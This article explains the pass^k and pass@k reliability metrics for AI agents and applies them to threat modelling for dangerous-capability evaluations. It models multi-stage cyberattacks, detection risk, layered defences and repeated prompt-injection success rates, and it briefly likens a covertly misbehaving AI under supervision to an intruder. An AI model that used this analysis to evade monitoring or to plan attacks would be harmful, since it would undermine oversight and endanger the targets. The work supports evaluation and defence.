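# Pass^k: Measuring Whether an AI Can Succeed Every Time, and When a Threat Depends on It

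## What pass^k measures and how it differs from pass@k

Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that an AI system succeeds on every one of k attempts at the same task. Researchers introduced it in 2024 to measure the reliability of AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling software tools and responding to the results. An older and better-known measure, pass@k ("pass at k"), is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An evaluator can compute both from the same set of runs, and they are equal when k = 1. If the system sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at a task, pass@k rises and pass^k falls as k grows.

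Companies that sell agents care about the difference because their customers do. The difference also matters when AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks. These tests often credit a model with a task if it succeeds once in several tries. Whether that is the right way to count depends on how reliably the model would have to succeed to cause the feared harm.

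### Why the same model passes once and fails the next time

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so identical prompts should give identical answers.

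A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers sent one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers varied because servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. That is occasionally enough to change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. When the researchers fixed the order of the arithmetic,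 all 1,000 answers were the same.

Using two names for the same birthplace is harmless, but in a long task a difference that small can decide the outcome, because the model reads its own earlier output at every later step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 software problems and found that two runs of the same agent typically diverge within the first 1% of their length. One pair, again at temperature 0, shared the first 93 tokens of reasoning about a change to the web framework Django. At the 94th token, one run went on to "search for" a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first then looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more widely, and solved the problem.

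Agents that deal with people face a further source of variation, since two customers with the same request will word it differently.

### Definitions and a worked example

A trial is one complete attempt by an AI system at a task, scored as success or failure. Suppose a system has probability p of succeeding on any one trial of a particular task, and that the trials are independent of one another. Then:

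- pass@1 = p, the single-attempt success rate (pass^1 is the same number);
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, since the only way to miss is to fail all k times;
- pass^k = p^k, since every trial has to succeed.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three trials, its chance of passing all of them (pass^k) is about 42%, and its chance of passing at least one (pass@k) is above 98%. Over ten trials, pass^k is under 6% and pass@k is practically 100%.

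Evaluators don't know p exactly, so they run the task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. This is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), or one minus the share of groups that contain only failures.

Take a system that succeeds in 8 trials out of 10. Its single-attempt rate is 80%. There are 120 ways to pick three trials from the ten and 56 ways to pick three from the eight successes, so pass^3 is 56/120, or 46.7%. Pass@3 is 100%, because with only two failures on record any group of three must include a success. (Cubing 80% would give 51.2%, but that shortcut runs high on average when trials are few.)

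| k | At least one success (pass@k) | All successes (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 62.2% |
| 3 | 100% | 46.7% |
| 8 | 100% | 2.2% |

*AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on testing agents in simulation, uses the last row to warn about systems that look ready after a good demonstration. The warning is fair, but 2.2% is an unstable estimate. It means that one of the 45 possible groups of eight trials contained only successes, and one more success in the original ten trials would have raised it to 20%.

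Evaluators calculate pass^k for each task in a benchmark, then average the results. The order matters because two systems with the same pass@1 can have very different pass^k scores. A system that always succeeds at half the tasks and never at the other half has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass^k of 50% for every k. A system with a 50% chance of success on every task also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass^8 is only 0.4%.

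### Where pass^k came from

Pass@k was already in use for code generation when Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter counterpart, pass^k, in *τ-bench* (also written tau-bench, for tool-agent-user interaction). Their argument starts from the consequences of a failed attempt. A programmer with good automated tests can have a model write ten versions of a function and keep whichever passes. Nine failures use only a little computing time, and the model only needs to find one solution. A customer-service agent gets one chance with each customer. If it cancels the wrong order, it doesn't help the customer that the agent would have handled the same request correctly on another day, and a company dealing with millions of requests needs consistency.

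The benchmark tests agents on 115 tasks for an imaginary online shop and 50 for an imaginary airline. The agent gets a policy document and a set of tools for reading and changing the company's database. A second language model, GPT-4, plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees. In one script, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money. Each script is written so that the company's policy and the customer's wishes together allow only one correct result.

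That made scoring easy. However the conversation goes, a program compares the database at the end with the one correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contained the information the customer asked for. Since the script and the starting database are the same in every trial, repeated trials show whether the agent can handle different wordings of the same request. The authors acknowledge that an agent can pass this check even if it breaks the rules by making the right change without first getting the customer's consent.

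GPT-4o, the best model tested, succeeded on 61.2% of single attempts in the shop and 35.2% at the airline. Its pass^8 in the shop was below 25%. These 2024 results are a poor guide to what models can do now, but they show how the measure behaves. If GPT-4o had had a 61.2% chance of success on every shop task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual figure was much higher, which means GPT-4o got a core of tasks right nearly every time and was erratic on a larger group. A little of the erratic behaviour came from the test. The researchers read through 40 failed conversations and attributed four to mistakes or ambiguities in the customer's script, which they then corrected.

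Newer models do better but still show the gap. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks in the same style, with 20 trials each and a stricter check for unwanted side effects. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and passed all 20 trials on 47.5% of tasks. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), scored 57.4% and 17.6%. The two models differ by about nine points on a single attempt and about thirty on all 20. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 trials but only 10.9% of them every time. Li and colleagues call this difference the "discovery-reliability gap". It also appears in programming, where automated tests make retries easy. On *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores for passing at least one of three trials are two to three times as high as scores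 for passing all three.

### Why tests for dangerous capabilities count a single success

A company deciding whether to put an agent in front of customers wants to know how often it will fail. Someone testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack usually wants to know first whether it can do the task at all. One success is much stronger evidence on that question than one failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes this argument in terms of lower bounds: a model that has completed a task once has the capability, at least in that setting, whereas a failure may only reflect a poor prompt or missing tools.

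The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, gave a second reason. In its planned tests of model autonomy, a model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that a model with a 10% success rate could "likely be easily improved" to a much higher one. The policy put its safety margin in a deliberately low threshold, where passing half of the tasks would raise the alarm. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, quotes a later Anthropic evaluation report that still used one success in ten tries.

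The expectation behind the rule is empirical and could be wrong in a given case. Pass@k describes the model as it stands. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k neither predicts how well the model would perform after further training nor sets a limit on that performance.

A third reason is that attempts may cost very little. Irregular, a company that tests the cyber capabilities of AI models, notes in *When Success Rates Mislead* that a single attempt may cost so little that an attacker could afford hundreds. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. If the attacker can see which attempt worked, and failures have no other consequences, the 95% is a better measure of the threat than the 1%.

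Developers have not always allowed models multiple attempts, and the choice can greatly change a result. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of tests published by the leading companies, criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for allowing only one attempt on AI research tasks, although real users can often try several times and keep the best output. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of this kind, then about 0.72 for the same model after recalculating to allow for multiple attempts.

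The opposite complaint is that pass@k makes almost anything look capable, given enough attempts. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, calls the measure "exponentially forgiving" and illustrates this with dice. A twenty-sided die lands on any chosen face 5% of the time, but its pass@100, the chance of getting that face at least once in 100 rolls, is 99.4%. Brooker would keep pass@k for simple tasks where answers can be checked reliably and no one is waiting for the result, and prefers pass^k where people need several steps to all work.

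Brooker's objection is about ordinary software, but it also applies to risk. Under the one-in-ten rule, a model that succeeds at a dangerous task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of being credited with it. If a harm required the model to succeed at that task five times in a row, with no second chances, the probability would be one in 100,000. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes Anthropic as writing that "consistent success" on one set of hacking challenges was probably a minimum requirement for real help with cyber operations, partly because real systems resist repeated attempts at intrusion.

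A high best-of-k score may overstate the risk from a threat that requires the AI to succeed every time. How often this happens depends on how many real threats require that, and on whether attackers can make occasional success dependable by retrying, checking or running many copies at once.

Pass^k alone is not enough to estimate the probability that an AI completes an attack, because it measures success across k repetitions of one task, while an attack consists of different stages, each with its own chance of failure.

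## Deciding whether a threat needs success every time

To estimate risk from a test score, an assessor has to know how many times the AI can try and how many times it must succeed. These numbers often change partway through an attack. Someone writing a program to exploit a software flaw can try hundreds of versions on their own computer without anyone else knowing about the failures. Once that person is inside a company's network, one clumsy command can alert the security team. It therefore makes sense to divide a threat pathway (the sequence of events required for an AI capability to lead to a specified harm) into stages and choose a measure for each one.

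In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) say that whether a model that succeeds at 5% of tasks is dangerous depends on the threat. Their main example is a model that might help software developers attack the critical infrastructure they work for. They suggest a danger threshold of 10% for this threat, meaning that one time in ten the model writes code that spreads through the network and does damage. A customer-service agent that worked one time in ten would be too unreliable to use, but an attacker who succeeded that often would give the operator of a power station good reason to worry. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes a related point about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. The rule for combining several attempts into one score determines what the score estimates, so two "attack success rates" may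 measure different things.

### Five questions about each stage

A failure is terminal if it ends the pathway, because someone discovers the attempt or the attacker loses something needed to try again. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models when a state should use a secret means of getting into a rival's computers. It defines the "stealth" of such a means as the probability that it will still work next time if the state uses it now. A means with a stealth of 0.9 at every use lasts for ten uses on average, compared with two at a stealth of 0.5.

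Discovery is a terminal failure for an attack only if it comes before the harm. The case studies include one attack that relied heavily on stealth and one that used very little. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, sped the machines up in short bursts and hid the change from the control panel. It escaped detection for 17 months. The Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco had very little stealth, and the company finished cleaning up within four days, but by then the attack had spread to 30,000 workstations.

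Whether a threat needs success every time depends partly on whether the attacker can tell success from failure before acting on the result. Suppose a model writes ten programs, each with a 20% chance of working. An attacker who can test all ten in private has an 89% chance of finding at least one that works, but an attacker who has to choose one without testing it has a 20% chance, however many the model writes.

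It also matters whether a success lasts. A stolen password may work for months, so an attacker who fails at the next stage can try again from there. Suppose an attack has ten stages, each with a 50% chance of success per attempt. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the chance of finishing within ten runs is 1%, from 1 − (1 − 0.5^10)^10. If the attacker keeps the stages already passed and gets ten attempts at each, the chance is 99%, from (1 − 0.5^10)^10. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) considers this more dangerous kind of attacker, for whom a defence stays broken once they have broken it.

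It also matters whether attempts can run in parallel. Many copies of an AI working at once can make many attempts quickly, but the extra attempts help only if they differ. Computer worms have long been able to attack on a huge scale, but Lohn points out that defences that hold against one attempt will typically hold against a million repetitions of the same technique. Lohn worries that AI agents could make each attempt different. *Defense in Depth* (2019), an earlier paper by Lohn, found that similarity among attackers matters more than similarity among defences. Parallel attempts can also share a terminal failure. If 50 copies are working inside one network, an alarm set off by any of them may end the attack for all of them.

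The last question is whether the harm grows with the number of successes. A spy who wants one document is finished after stealing it, but a fraudster wants as many victims as possible. For fraud, the single-attempt success rate is the useful number, since 100,000 calls with a 2% success rate produce 2,000 victims on average. Over those calls, pass@k would be practically 100% and pass^k practically zero, and neither would show the size of the loss.

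### Choosing a formula

Four kinds of stage have simple formulas. In each, p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, k is the number of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The last two columns are for ten attempts, except in the bottom row.

| What the attacker needs | Example | Formula | p = 10% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success | Finding a flaw in a private copy of a program | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 65% | Over 99.99% |
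| At least m successes | Stealing eight of the ten keys to a shared account | Sum of C(k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(k − i) for i from m to k | 1 in 2.7 million | 93% |
| Success every time | Keeping up a false identity through ten conversations | p^k | 1 in 10 billion | 35% |
| Success on the only attempt | Using a stolen one-time code | p | 10% | 90% |

Under the binomial formula for at least m successes, having many targets helps an attacker if the required share of successes, m/k, is below p, and hurts if it is above p. Suppose an attacker succeeds against 10% of targets and needs 30% of them. The chance of getting three or more out of ten is 7%, while the chance of getting 30 or more out of 100 is about one in 40 million. If the attacker needs only 5 of the 100, the chance is 98%.

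When the requirement exactly equals the average, the chance of meeting it moves towards one half as the number of attempts grows. In 1693, Samuel Pepys asked Isaac Newton whether it is easiest to throw at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. Pepys expected eighteen dice to be best, but Newton worked out that six were. The chances are 67%, 62% and 60%, respectively.

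### Retrying until someone notices

Many stages allow retries but put the attacker at some risk each time. A wrong password usually has no consequences, but several in a row may lock the account. Neither pass@k nor pass^k describes this, since a failure is sometimes harmless and sometimes final.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and fails terminally with probability d. Otherwise it fails harmlessly and the attacker can try again. Let V be the chance of succeeding eventually. The first attempt may succeed straight away, with probability p. Or it may fail harmlessly, with probability 1 − p − d, which puts the attacker back at the start with the same chance V as before. So

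V = p + (1 − p − d)V,

and solving for V gives

V = p / (p + d).

The dice game craps works the same way. A player who needs to roll a 4 before a 7 has a 3 in 36 chance of winning on each roll and a 6 in 36 chance of losing. Any other roll changes nothing, so the overall chance of winning is 3/(3 + 6), or one third.

With p fixed at 10%, the result depends heavily on d:

| Chance of terminal failure per attempt (d) | Eventual success at one stage | Success over ten such stages |
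|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 39% |
| 5% | 67% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 25% | About 1 in a million |

The usual test scores don't measure any of this. A model that succeeds on 10% of single attempts has a pass@100 of 99.997%. Multiplying the single-attempt rate over ten stages gives a one in ten billion chance of completing them all, while multiplying pass@100 gives 99.97%. The true chance could be 39% or one in a million, depending on a number that neither score includes.

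Without a deadline, only the ratio of p to d matters. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts and gets caught on 0.1% has the same 91% chance of eventually succeeding as one that succeeds on 10% and gets caught on 1%, though it needs about ten times as many attempts. Attackers therefore have a reason to work slowly if that lowers d proportionally more than p, and Lohn notes that they often hold back to avoid setting off alerts. If there is time for only k attempts, the chance is V multiplied by 1 − (1 − p − d)^k. With p at 10%, d at 1% and ten attempts, it falls from 91% to 63%.

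The formula also assumes that p and d stay the same from one attempt to the next. But p will rise if the attacker learns from failed attempts, and defenders who learn from those attempts will lower p and raise d.

Lohn uses a similar model to ask how many defences would hold off 100,000 separate attackers who can each retry and keep their progress. Each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking the next defence and a 5% chance of detection. Lohn calculates that with 15 defences the chance of even one attacker getting through is below 5%. This estimate is much too low because it gives every attacker the average number of attempts, 20 per defence, when the attackers who get through are mostly lucky ones who need far fewer.

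The retry formula allows for luck. If detection matters only when an attempt fails, as in Lohn's calculation, d is 4.75% and each attacker has a 51% chance of passing each defence. The chance of passing all 15 defences is about 4.5 in 100,000. With 100,000 attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is about 99%, and bringing that below 5% takes 22 defences. The correction doesn't change Lohn's general conclusion that a few more independent layers can make up for a very large increase in the number of attackers.

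### The attacker's dilemma and the intruder's dilemma

A failed attempt can get attackers caught before they try again, although people who work in security often say that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. The Provisional IRA said much the same in 1984, after its bomb at a Brighton hotel killed five people but left its main target, Margaret Thatcher, unhurt: "we have only to be lucky once". But detectives matched a palm print on a hotel registration card to the bomber, Patrick Magee. In June 1985 police arrested him and four other IRA members, and a planned summer of bombings at seaside resorts did not go ahead.

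Schneier (2017) makes a version of this argument about computer security in *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations*. He gives two main reasons why attack is generally easier than defence on the internet. Modern systems are very complex, and attackers can choose when and how to strike, while defenders have to protect against every type of attack. But he thinks operations by states are more evenly balanced, and cites the scholar Rebecca Slayton, who points out that a cyberattack involves much more than finding and exploiting one weakness.

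In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, Bejtlich (2009) says the defender's dilemma is that an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise a whole organization, while the intruder's dilemma is that the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to start responding. Bejtlich adds that the chance of discovery rises as the intruder spreads to more systems. If each action has a 2% chance of giving the intruder away, the intruder has a 36% chance of staying hidden after 50 actions and less than a 2% chance after 200.

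Bejtlich also gives a reason to be careful with this argument, which is that security teams often don't own the computers they are meant to watch and can't detect what they can't see. In a badly monitored network, the chance of detecting each action may be so small that the intruder can make many mistakes. Whether a stage allows mistakes therefore depends on the target as well as the kind of attack.

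Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin, took the intruder's dilemma further in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They divide an intrusion into seven phases, from researching the target to acting inside its network, and call the sequence a "kill chain". An intruder has to get through all seven, so blocking any one of them stops the intrusion. They also see repetition as a weakness for intruders, because intruders reuse tools and defenders learn from each failure what to look for. In their illustration, defenders block an attempt in December and find a previously unknown exploit in it. The intruder comes back in March with the same exploit but new ways of packaging and delivering it, and gets past some of the older defences. By June the defenders have protection across most of the chain.

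Hutchins and colleagues' conclusion that such attackers have no inherent advantage goes too far as a general rule. Blocking one phase stops one intrusion, but an attacker who can come back next month still has another attempt. The argument works if defenders adapt faster than attackers do, a condition the paper states.

Both dilemmas are real, but they usually apply at different points in the same attack. Outside the network, an attacker can easily retry, and one success may be enough. Once the intruder is inside, each action is another chance to make a mistake that ends the attack. This is one reason OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists consistency among the skills that past severe cyber incidents required. An AI that misbehaved covertly under supervision would be in the same position as the intruder if a single discovery were enough to stop it.

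### When the safeguard has to succeed every time

When an attacker needs only one success, the all-of-k calculation applies to the defence, which must hold every time. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of stopping all of 1,000 independent attempts, and it is more likely than not to have failed by the 693rd. Improving the safeguard to 99.99% raises its chance of stopping all 1,000 to 90%, but if the attacker can make 10,000 attempts, the chance of stopping them all is again 37%.

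Published tests of AI models show that an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed, although the attempts are clearly not independent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections against that model, now an old one, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The actual rates were lower probably because some attacks had a good chance of working and others had almost none, so repeating the weak ones added little.

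The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that one prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the model was operating a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Retrying doesn't help an attacker if p, the chance of success on each attempt, is zero, and a formula that uses one average p for every setting will hide such cases.

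A developer can avoid some of this confusion by publishing both the share of individual attacks that succeed and the share of test scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both numbers for its safety tests, which used an automated attack tool called Shade that tries many routes that lead nowhere. Individual attacks rarely worked in any area. At least one attack succeeded in fewer than half of the scenarios that sought harmful biological or chemical help, but in most scenarios in the other areas, including cyberattacks and influence operations. Someone who looked only at the success rate of individual attacks would think the model almost equally safe in all areas.

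Defenders can use the all-of-k calculation to their advantage by adding layers, so that an attacker has to beat every layer in the same attempt. If an attacker has a chance p of passing each of s layers, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − p^s)^k. In Lohn's example, ten weak defences each fail 43% of the time. A single attempt passes all ten about once in 4,600, so five attempts have a 0.1% chance of causing a breach, while a million would almost certainly cause one. With 25 such defences, the risk from a million attempts would be below 0.1%.

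These figures depend on the layers failing independently. If one administrator's password can switch off ten defences, an attacker can get past all ten by stealing that password.

### Pathways that need both measures

A best-of-k score overstates the risk from a stage if a failure is likely to end the attack, if the attacker can't tell which attempt worked, or if the attacker has to succeed repeatedly. A single-attempt score understates the risk if the attacker can retry easily and in private, recognize a success, and keep the result. Most pathways contain stages of both kinds, so using one score for every stage will misjudge the risk even if the score is accurate.

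Suppose an attacker has to complete four stages:

- Write a working exploit in private, with a 5% chance per attempt and time for 100 attempts. The chance of success is 99.4%.
- Get into the target's network, with a 10% chance of success and a 1% chance of terminal failure per attempt. The chance of eventual success is 91%.
- Take 20 actions inside the network, each with a 95% chance of going unnoticed. The chance that all 20 do is 36%.
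- Carry out a final step that allows only one attempt, with a 60% chance of success.

Multiplying the four results gives a 19% chance of completing the attack. Using single-attempt success rates for all four stages would give about 0.1%, and using best-of-100 scores would give more than 99%. Improving the model's ability to write exploits would hardly change the 19%, because the model is already almost certain to pass that stage. Raising the chance of going unnoticed from 95% to 99% per action would increase the overall chance to 44%.

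The estimate is for one particular target. If the attacker would accept any of ten similar organizations, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is 88%. An assessor therefore has to decide whether the harm is an attack on a specific hospital or on any hospital. The second is much more likely, though its chance is probably slightly below 88% because a victim that discovers the exploit can warn the other nine.

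## Running repeated trials and estimating pass^k

The accuracy of a formula such as p^k depends on the accuracy of p. An evaluator estimates p by running a model many times on tasks that resemble one stage of the threat. This estimate depends heavily on choices the evaluator makes before the first run.

### Choosing k and the number of trials

The right k is the number of times the model must succeed for the threat to be carried out. If an intruder has to take 20 similar actions inside a network without anyone noticing, the evaluator needs pass^20, and pass^8 would overstate the danger. An evaluator who doesn't know k can publish pass^k for every k up to the number of trials, so that readers can look up the one they need.

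The number of trials per task, n, has to be at least k for the estimator C(c, k) / C(n, k), and should be several times larger if the evaluator cares about individual tasks. Li and colleagues ran the minimum for pass^20, which is 20 trials on each of the 507 business tasks in their Thinkingbox benchmark, for a total of 10,140 trials per model.

A fixed budget can pay for more tasks or for more trials of each task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* gives the variance of an average single-attempt score over M tasks with n trials each:

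variance = τ²/M + E[p(1 − p)]/(Mn),

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks and E[p(1 − p)] is the average noise in a single trial. Extra trials shrink only the second term. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 trials of each, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Someone who treated the 400 results as 400 separate tasks would have put it at 2.5 points and been far too confident. For a precise single-attempt score, it is therefore better to add tasks than trials. But one run per task reveals nothing about repetition, so a test of pass^k has to give up some breadth.

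### Identical prompts or close variants

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a repeated trial. Sending an identical prompt ten times measures how much the model's randomness affects the result. Sending ten slightly different versions also shows whether success depends on incidental details, such as a name or the order of two clauses. Identical prompts suit a threat in which the attacker keeps returning to one machine, and variants suit one in which the attacker moves through many similar machines. Thinkingbox mixes the two approaches by opening every trial of a task with the same customer message and having another model, GPT-5.4-mini, improvise any later replies.

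For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants written to test the same skill. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools. The strictest score, family pass^4, estimates the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

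| Model | One attempt | Same question, 4 out of 4 | Whole family, 16 out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Requiring GPT-6.2 Astra to answer the same question correctly four times lowers its score by only 0.3 points, because it mostly gets the same questions wrong every time. Adding the variants lowers its score by another five points. On average across all the models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

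Variants of a question can expose weaknesses that repeating one question would miss. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant, which was answered incorrectly in 78 of 108 runs. The other three questions received 11 wrong answers in total. An evaluator who repeated only one of those three would have thought the models almost perfect at this skill.

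The scores understate how well the models would do on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a small group of earlier models had got wrong. The scores also don't show that the models are less reliable than people. Human volunteers with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right, but each volunteer tried a question only once. If someone with that success rate made mistakes at random, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be about 21%.

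### Fixing the elicitation

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and computing budget that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's best performance. It has to stay the same throughout the trials, since a change partway through would mix the results of two systems. The evaluator can test prompts and settings on other tasks first, then keep them fixed for the trials.

Weak elicitation lowers an all-of-k score much more than a best-of-k score. On Humanity's First Exam, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a family pass^4 of 35.3% with little reasoning and 67.6% at maximum effort, but its chance of getting at least one of the 16 answers right was above 99% at both settings. A developer who tests for dangerous capabilities at a low-effort setting could therefore measure best-of-k performance accurately and still badly underestimate how reliable the model would be for an attacker willing to pay for more computing.

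More reasoning helps some tasks more than others. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its family score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on questions about what a picture shows.

Li and colleagues ran most of their models at medium effort and capped each response at 4,096 tokens, so the Thinkingbox scores may well be lower than the same models could reach. Every trial has to start from the same state, so each one gets its own copy of the company's database. Otherwise, a refund left over from one trial could make the next easier or impossible.

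If a real attacker could check the model's work in private and have it try again before acting, each trial should include those retries, because the attacker would have no reason to settle for the first draft.

### Which failures to count

A small rate of false failures can make a pass^k estimate much too low. If 1% of trials fail because a server drops the connection, a perfect model will pass 20 in a row only 82% of the time. Thinkingbox counts such errors as failures of the model, which is reasonable for a company buying a service but not for someone estimating what a model can do.

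Humanity's First Exam keeps the types of failure apart. Of 5,823 failed runs, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals and 2% ran out of output tokens. Only five were faults in the testing software. Each type calls for different treatment:

- Software and connection errors should lead to a fresh run. The evaluator should set the rule in advance and apply it to every such error, including those in runs that seemed to be going badly.
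- Running out of tokens is a failure under that budget. If an attacker could afford a larger budget, the evaluator should raise the limit.
- Refusals count if the attacker would face them too. They don't count if the attacker can remove them, for example by retraining a model whose weights are public. When this is unclear, the evaluator can report both scores.

The difference can be several points even when refusals are rare. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its runs on these harmless questions. Counting those refusals as correct would raise its family score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

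Evaluators need to check tasks for faults by hand. After Kelly and colleagues removed questions that people found hard, they audited the remaining 251 families and threw out 115 for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and similar faults. A task with a wrong reference answer has a pass^k of zero for any model that answers correctly. Evaluators should therefore read the transcripts of tasks that a model never passes. They should also read those of tasks it passes 19 times out of 20, because the single failure may be a grading error.

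Graders can also pass failed trials. Li and colleagues looked back at 79,853 failed trials and found that in 81% of them the agent had changed something in the database and then finished normally. A grader that checked only for those two things would have passed that 81%.

Simulated customers can also make mistakes. Two AI judges flagged 6.3% of 19,390 customer replies in Thinkingbox for contradicting the script or making up something important. The rate was 1.7% in conversations with Claude Opus 5 and 23.9% with GPT-5.2. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked, so the true rates are probably lower, but comparisons between models may still be slightly unfair.

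### Two ways to estimate pass^k

With a clean count of c successes in n trials, the evaluator can estimate pass^k in two common ways. The estimator already described is C(c, k) / C(n, k). The plug-in estimator, (c/n)^k, treats the observed success rate as the true one. For 8 successes in 10 trials and k = 8, the first gives 2.2% and the second gives 16.8%.

The first estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true pass^k. The plug-in estimator is biased upwards whenever k is more than 1 and the model sometimes fails. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* explains the bias by noting that (c/n)^k is the probability of drawing k successes from the record when each trial is put back before the next draw. The same success can therefore be counted several times, although counting it twice is no evidence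 that the model can succeed twice.

The table shows how the two estimators behave if the true success rate is 80%, so that the true pass^8 is 16.8%.

| Successes in 10 trials | Chance of this result | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 | 20% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 6 or fewer | 12% | 0% | 1.7% or less |
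| *Average* | | *16.8%* | *28.7%* |

The unbiased estimator is right on average, but a single experiment gives an estimate close to the true value only if the model succeeds in exactly nine of the ten trials, which happens 27% of the time. The plug-in estimator looks smoother, but its standard deviation is nearly as large (29 points against 30), and it overestimates by 12 points on average. Neither is much use for a single task with ten trials. Over a benchmark of 500 such tasks, the random errors largely cancel, leaving a standard error of about 1.3 points, but the plug-in estimator's 12-point bias remains. An average over many tasks should therefore use the unbiased estimator.

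Li and colleagues chose the plug-in estimator for Thinkingbox. Their reason is that the unbiased one gives zero for every task with fewer than k successes, so it can hardly tell weak models apart. With 20 trials and k = 20, the choice means that a task the model passed 19 times counts as 36% of a success. The paper also lists how many tasks each model passed in all 20 trials. Dividing by 507 gives the unbiased estimate, which can be set beside the published one:

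| Model | One attempt | Published pass^20 | Tasks passed 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 231 (45.6%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 128 (25.2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 82 (16.2%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 68 (13.4%) |
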